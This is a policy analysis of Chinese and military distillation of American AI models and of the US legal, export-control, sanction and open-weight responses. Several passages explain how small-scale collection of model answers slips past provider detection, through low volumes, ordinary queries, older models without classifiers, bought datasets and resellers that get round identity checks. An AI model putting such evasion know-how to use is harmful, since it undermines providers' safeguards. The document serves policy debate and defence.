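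OpenAI already passes warning signs to other providers, and it gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. But Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member of the forum in June 2026, although the security agencies later listed its Grok models among those that Chinese companies had distilled.

### Why a small military project is hard to notice

Providers have built their defences against large-scale distillation campaigns, but a military laboratory with a narrow purpose may need only a few thousand answers. Collecting 5,000 answers over a month takes about 170 requests a day, and one busy programmer with an AI coding tool could easily make more than that. The traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

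The questions may not stand out either. The July campaign that OpenAI detected involved only about four requests per user during its two busiest days, but the company could link them because they shared a pattern for extracting reasoning. But someone who wants examples of translated manuals, sorted messages or short descriptions of code can ask for them openly, as ordinary businesses do. Finished answers are enough to train a model for such tasks, so protecting the hidden reasoning makes little difference.

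The laboratory also doesn't need the newest model. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's new two-stage classifier runs on five of its most capable models, and older or weaker ones may not have it. This makes sense if the aim is to stop commercial rivals, but the Chinese military researchers chose teacher models that were already far from the frontier.

A small project may not need to deal with the provider at all. The PLA researchers who trained a model to summarise code could have used GPT-3.5 answers that an American university had published. Tom's Hardware says that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct extraction, and one such purchase might be enough for a buyer with modest needs.

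Identity checks are probably the best defence against small-scale collection of a model's answers, because someone who fails the check can't ask even one question. But they work only if the person who passes the check is the one who uses the account, and resellers sell access to people who haven't passed it. Any military laboratory willing to use an intermediary will therefore probably still be able to collect answers on a small scale, though a few thousand examples can teach only narrow skills.

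### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

The most straightforward legal objection to unauthorised distillation is that the customer broke a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A laboratory that downloads a model's published answers, or buys a set of conversations from a data vendor, may never have accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. If it did, the developer would still have to sue a Chinese state institution and collect the damages.

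In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS notes that the named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A private company's lawsuit can shut down the infrastructure such a service uses, but the operators can start again elsewhere under another name.

Copyright gives the developers even less protection. American law protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself probably has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in an answer to the customer. Even if the text were protected, copyright would cover its wording, and a distiller wants the skill behind it. American developers also have a reason to be cautious, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use. If a court accepted a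 broad claim against distillers, authors might have a better argument against the developers.

Trade-secret law is also a poor fit for a model's ordinary answers. LawAI, a research institute, points out that the law protects only information its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, while anyone with an account can obtain a model's answers. It thinks the best counter-argument is that a distiller who collects answers in bulk through a network of disguised accounts learns more than an ordinary customer could. Some distillers have also been accused of extracting information that providers normally hide.

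Hidden reasoning seems a much better candidate for a trade secret than visible answers, because developers encrypt it and block attempts to read it. If so, these technical defences also have a legal benefit, since each is evidence that the developer tried to keep the information secret. The defences would not help against someone who trained only on visible answers.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that prosecutors might do better using the American law against unauthorised computer access than trade-secret law, because the accused companies used fraudulent credentials. The article also acknowledges that an indictment against someone in China would be difficult to enforce. It might have little effect on a PLA officer who never travels to the United States.

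### American policy on distillation

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were carrying out "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office announced that the government would share information with American companies, help them defend themselves and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published some of that information in a joint advisory, which gave companies advice but imposed no new legal duties.

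The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of those responsible. The committee of government departments that decides on export restrictions would then have to formally consider each one listed, and the president could freeze their assets. In June, the bill had not yet become law, and CNAS urged Congress to enact it.

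American export controls have a large gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers them, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. But CNAS points out that BIS doesn't count cloud computing or answers from a model's API as controlled items. An American company may therefore still be allowed to let a listed organisation query its model, though the listing should make the company more careful.

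Adding a company to the Entity List may achieve little by itself. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Zhipu would have had to get around Anthropic's own ban on Chinese companies, and the export rules added little to that obstacle. The National University of Defense Technology has been on the list since 2015, so the threat of being added can't deter it.

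Listed companies can also set up subsidiaries that aren't on the list. A rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China, according to Just Security.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), another bill that CNAS supports, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, including access through a model's API. The November 2026 rule on renting chips in third countries could make it harder for a distiller to train a student model, but not to collect the teacher model's answers, which doesn't require those chips. The rule could slow a large commercial developer while barely affecting a laboratory that wants to fine-tune a small model on one server.

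### Published weights

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public. A company needs no licence to post a scientific paper on a website, even though a foreign armed force can read it. The same principle covers model weights that anyone can download without restriction. BIS could hardly control each later transfer even if the rules did apply, because recipients can copy a publicly posted file from a server in any country.

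In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first American export control aimed specifically at model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models whose weights had been published. Pre-training the base model of DeepSeek's R1 took only about a thirtieth of that amount, so the rule would not have covered R1 even if an American company had built it and kept it closed.

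The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited where companies could send unpublished model weights, mainly to prevent theft and diversion. It would not have stopped distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights, and it would not have restricted the open-weight models that the PLA could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to begin complying.

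Congress could try to restrict the publication of model weights, but that would raise a constitutional question. In a dispute over the export of encryption software, an American appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also covers model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read. The government might have a stronger case for restricting a model proven capable of serious harm than for restricting open weights in general.

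Developers can, without waiting for a law, withhold a model that proves too capable in a dangerous field, delay its release while defenders repair their systems, or leave some kinds of material out of its training data. Leaving material out is more durable than training a model to refuse, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But a user who has the missing material can try to train the model on it, and armed forces have plenty of material about weapons. Leaving out knowledge is also impractical where the civilian and military skills are the same. For example, a model that is good at repairing software will know a great deal about how software fails.

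### Sanctions or better defences

Supporters of sanctions think private defences can't change distillers' incentives. According to an article in Just Security, a successful distiller gains a great deal and risks almost nothing, and closing accounts doesn't change that. The article proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. A presidential order could then bar American cloud companies from providing them with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the individuals and resellers involved. The president would cut the companies off from the American financial system altogether only if they continued distilling.

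CNAS recommends a similar escalation but would start the financial sanctions with the resellers. That is probably more useful against military users, because a PLA laboratory has few foreign assets to freeze but may depend on the same intermediaries as everyone else. Having fewer resellers would raise prices for all their customers, although the smallest collectors would notice the increase least.

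Sanctions also carry considerable risks. Just Security warns that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and that the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. Sanctions could also disrupt businesses that already use Chinese models. Existing copies of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models would remain on people's servers, so sanctions would have to work by making future models weaker.

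Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has emphasised technical solutions more than his company's lobbying might suggest. He told reporters that the public was right to care about distillation but that solving it was "ultimately" a technical question. Just Security had called private defences insufficient, drawing on the campaigns disclosed in February. The results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the autumn give Brockman's view more support than it had then, but they don't settle the matter, because both companies measured their own success and concentrated on hidden reasoning. Governments can also impose sanctions while developers improve their defences, and both companies have asked the government for help.

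### Limits on release

Supporters of limits on open weights argue that publication is irreversible and that a developer can't choose who uses a published model. On this view, a company that bars the PLA from its API makes that ban pointless if it then publishes a comparable model.

Supporters of open models reply that armed forces are a small minority of users. Hospitals, universities and small companies use open weights to keep their data on their own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. Defenders can also inspect an open model and adapt it to protect their systems. In November 2024 Meta argued that the United States gains if the world builds on American open models, and the Pentagon has since sought open models for its classified networks.

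The value of American limits on publishing open-weight models depends largely on who publishes the strongest open model in a dangerous field, which at present is often a Chinese company. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports an American government assessment that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model so far. An American ban on publishing weaker models would therefore deny the PLA very little, and it would push other users towards Chinese suppliers. The argument for limits would be much stronger if an American developer planned to publish a model well ahead of anything China had released, because delaying it by even a few months could matter, especially for cyber operations.

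### The Chinese response

Chinese officials and scholars defend distillation as a standard technique and accuse American companies of hypocrisy because they also train on other people's work. Just Security takes the charge seriously enough to answer it. The charge is hard to dismiss because Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a case over pirated books, as KultureGeek notes. The comparison doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it weakens the claim that American developers are defending a settled principle about who may train on whose text.

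The legal scholar Han Shuo proposes a law that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee. This amounts to a compulsory licence, which governments have long used for patents, for instance to let local companies make a medicine that the patent holder won't supply cheaply. The law would give American companies some payment and Chinese developers legal certainty at home.

It would not give the developers access, because a Chinese law can't make Anthropic answer a question from Beijing, and using a false identity to get an answer would still break American law. The fee would also be difficult to set, since nobody can yet measure how much a student model gained from a particular teacher model. American companies would presumably refuse on principle, because they bar Chinese customers partly to keep their models away from the PLA, which a fee would not do.

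In September 2026 the Chinese government warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese restrictions on American AI companies would have little effect, because those companies sell almost nothing in China. Just Security therefore expects any serious retaliation to involve minerals. That would hurt American manufacturers, including arms makers that need rare-earth magnets, and the PLA would still have the models it had already downloaded.
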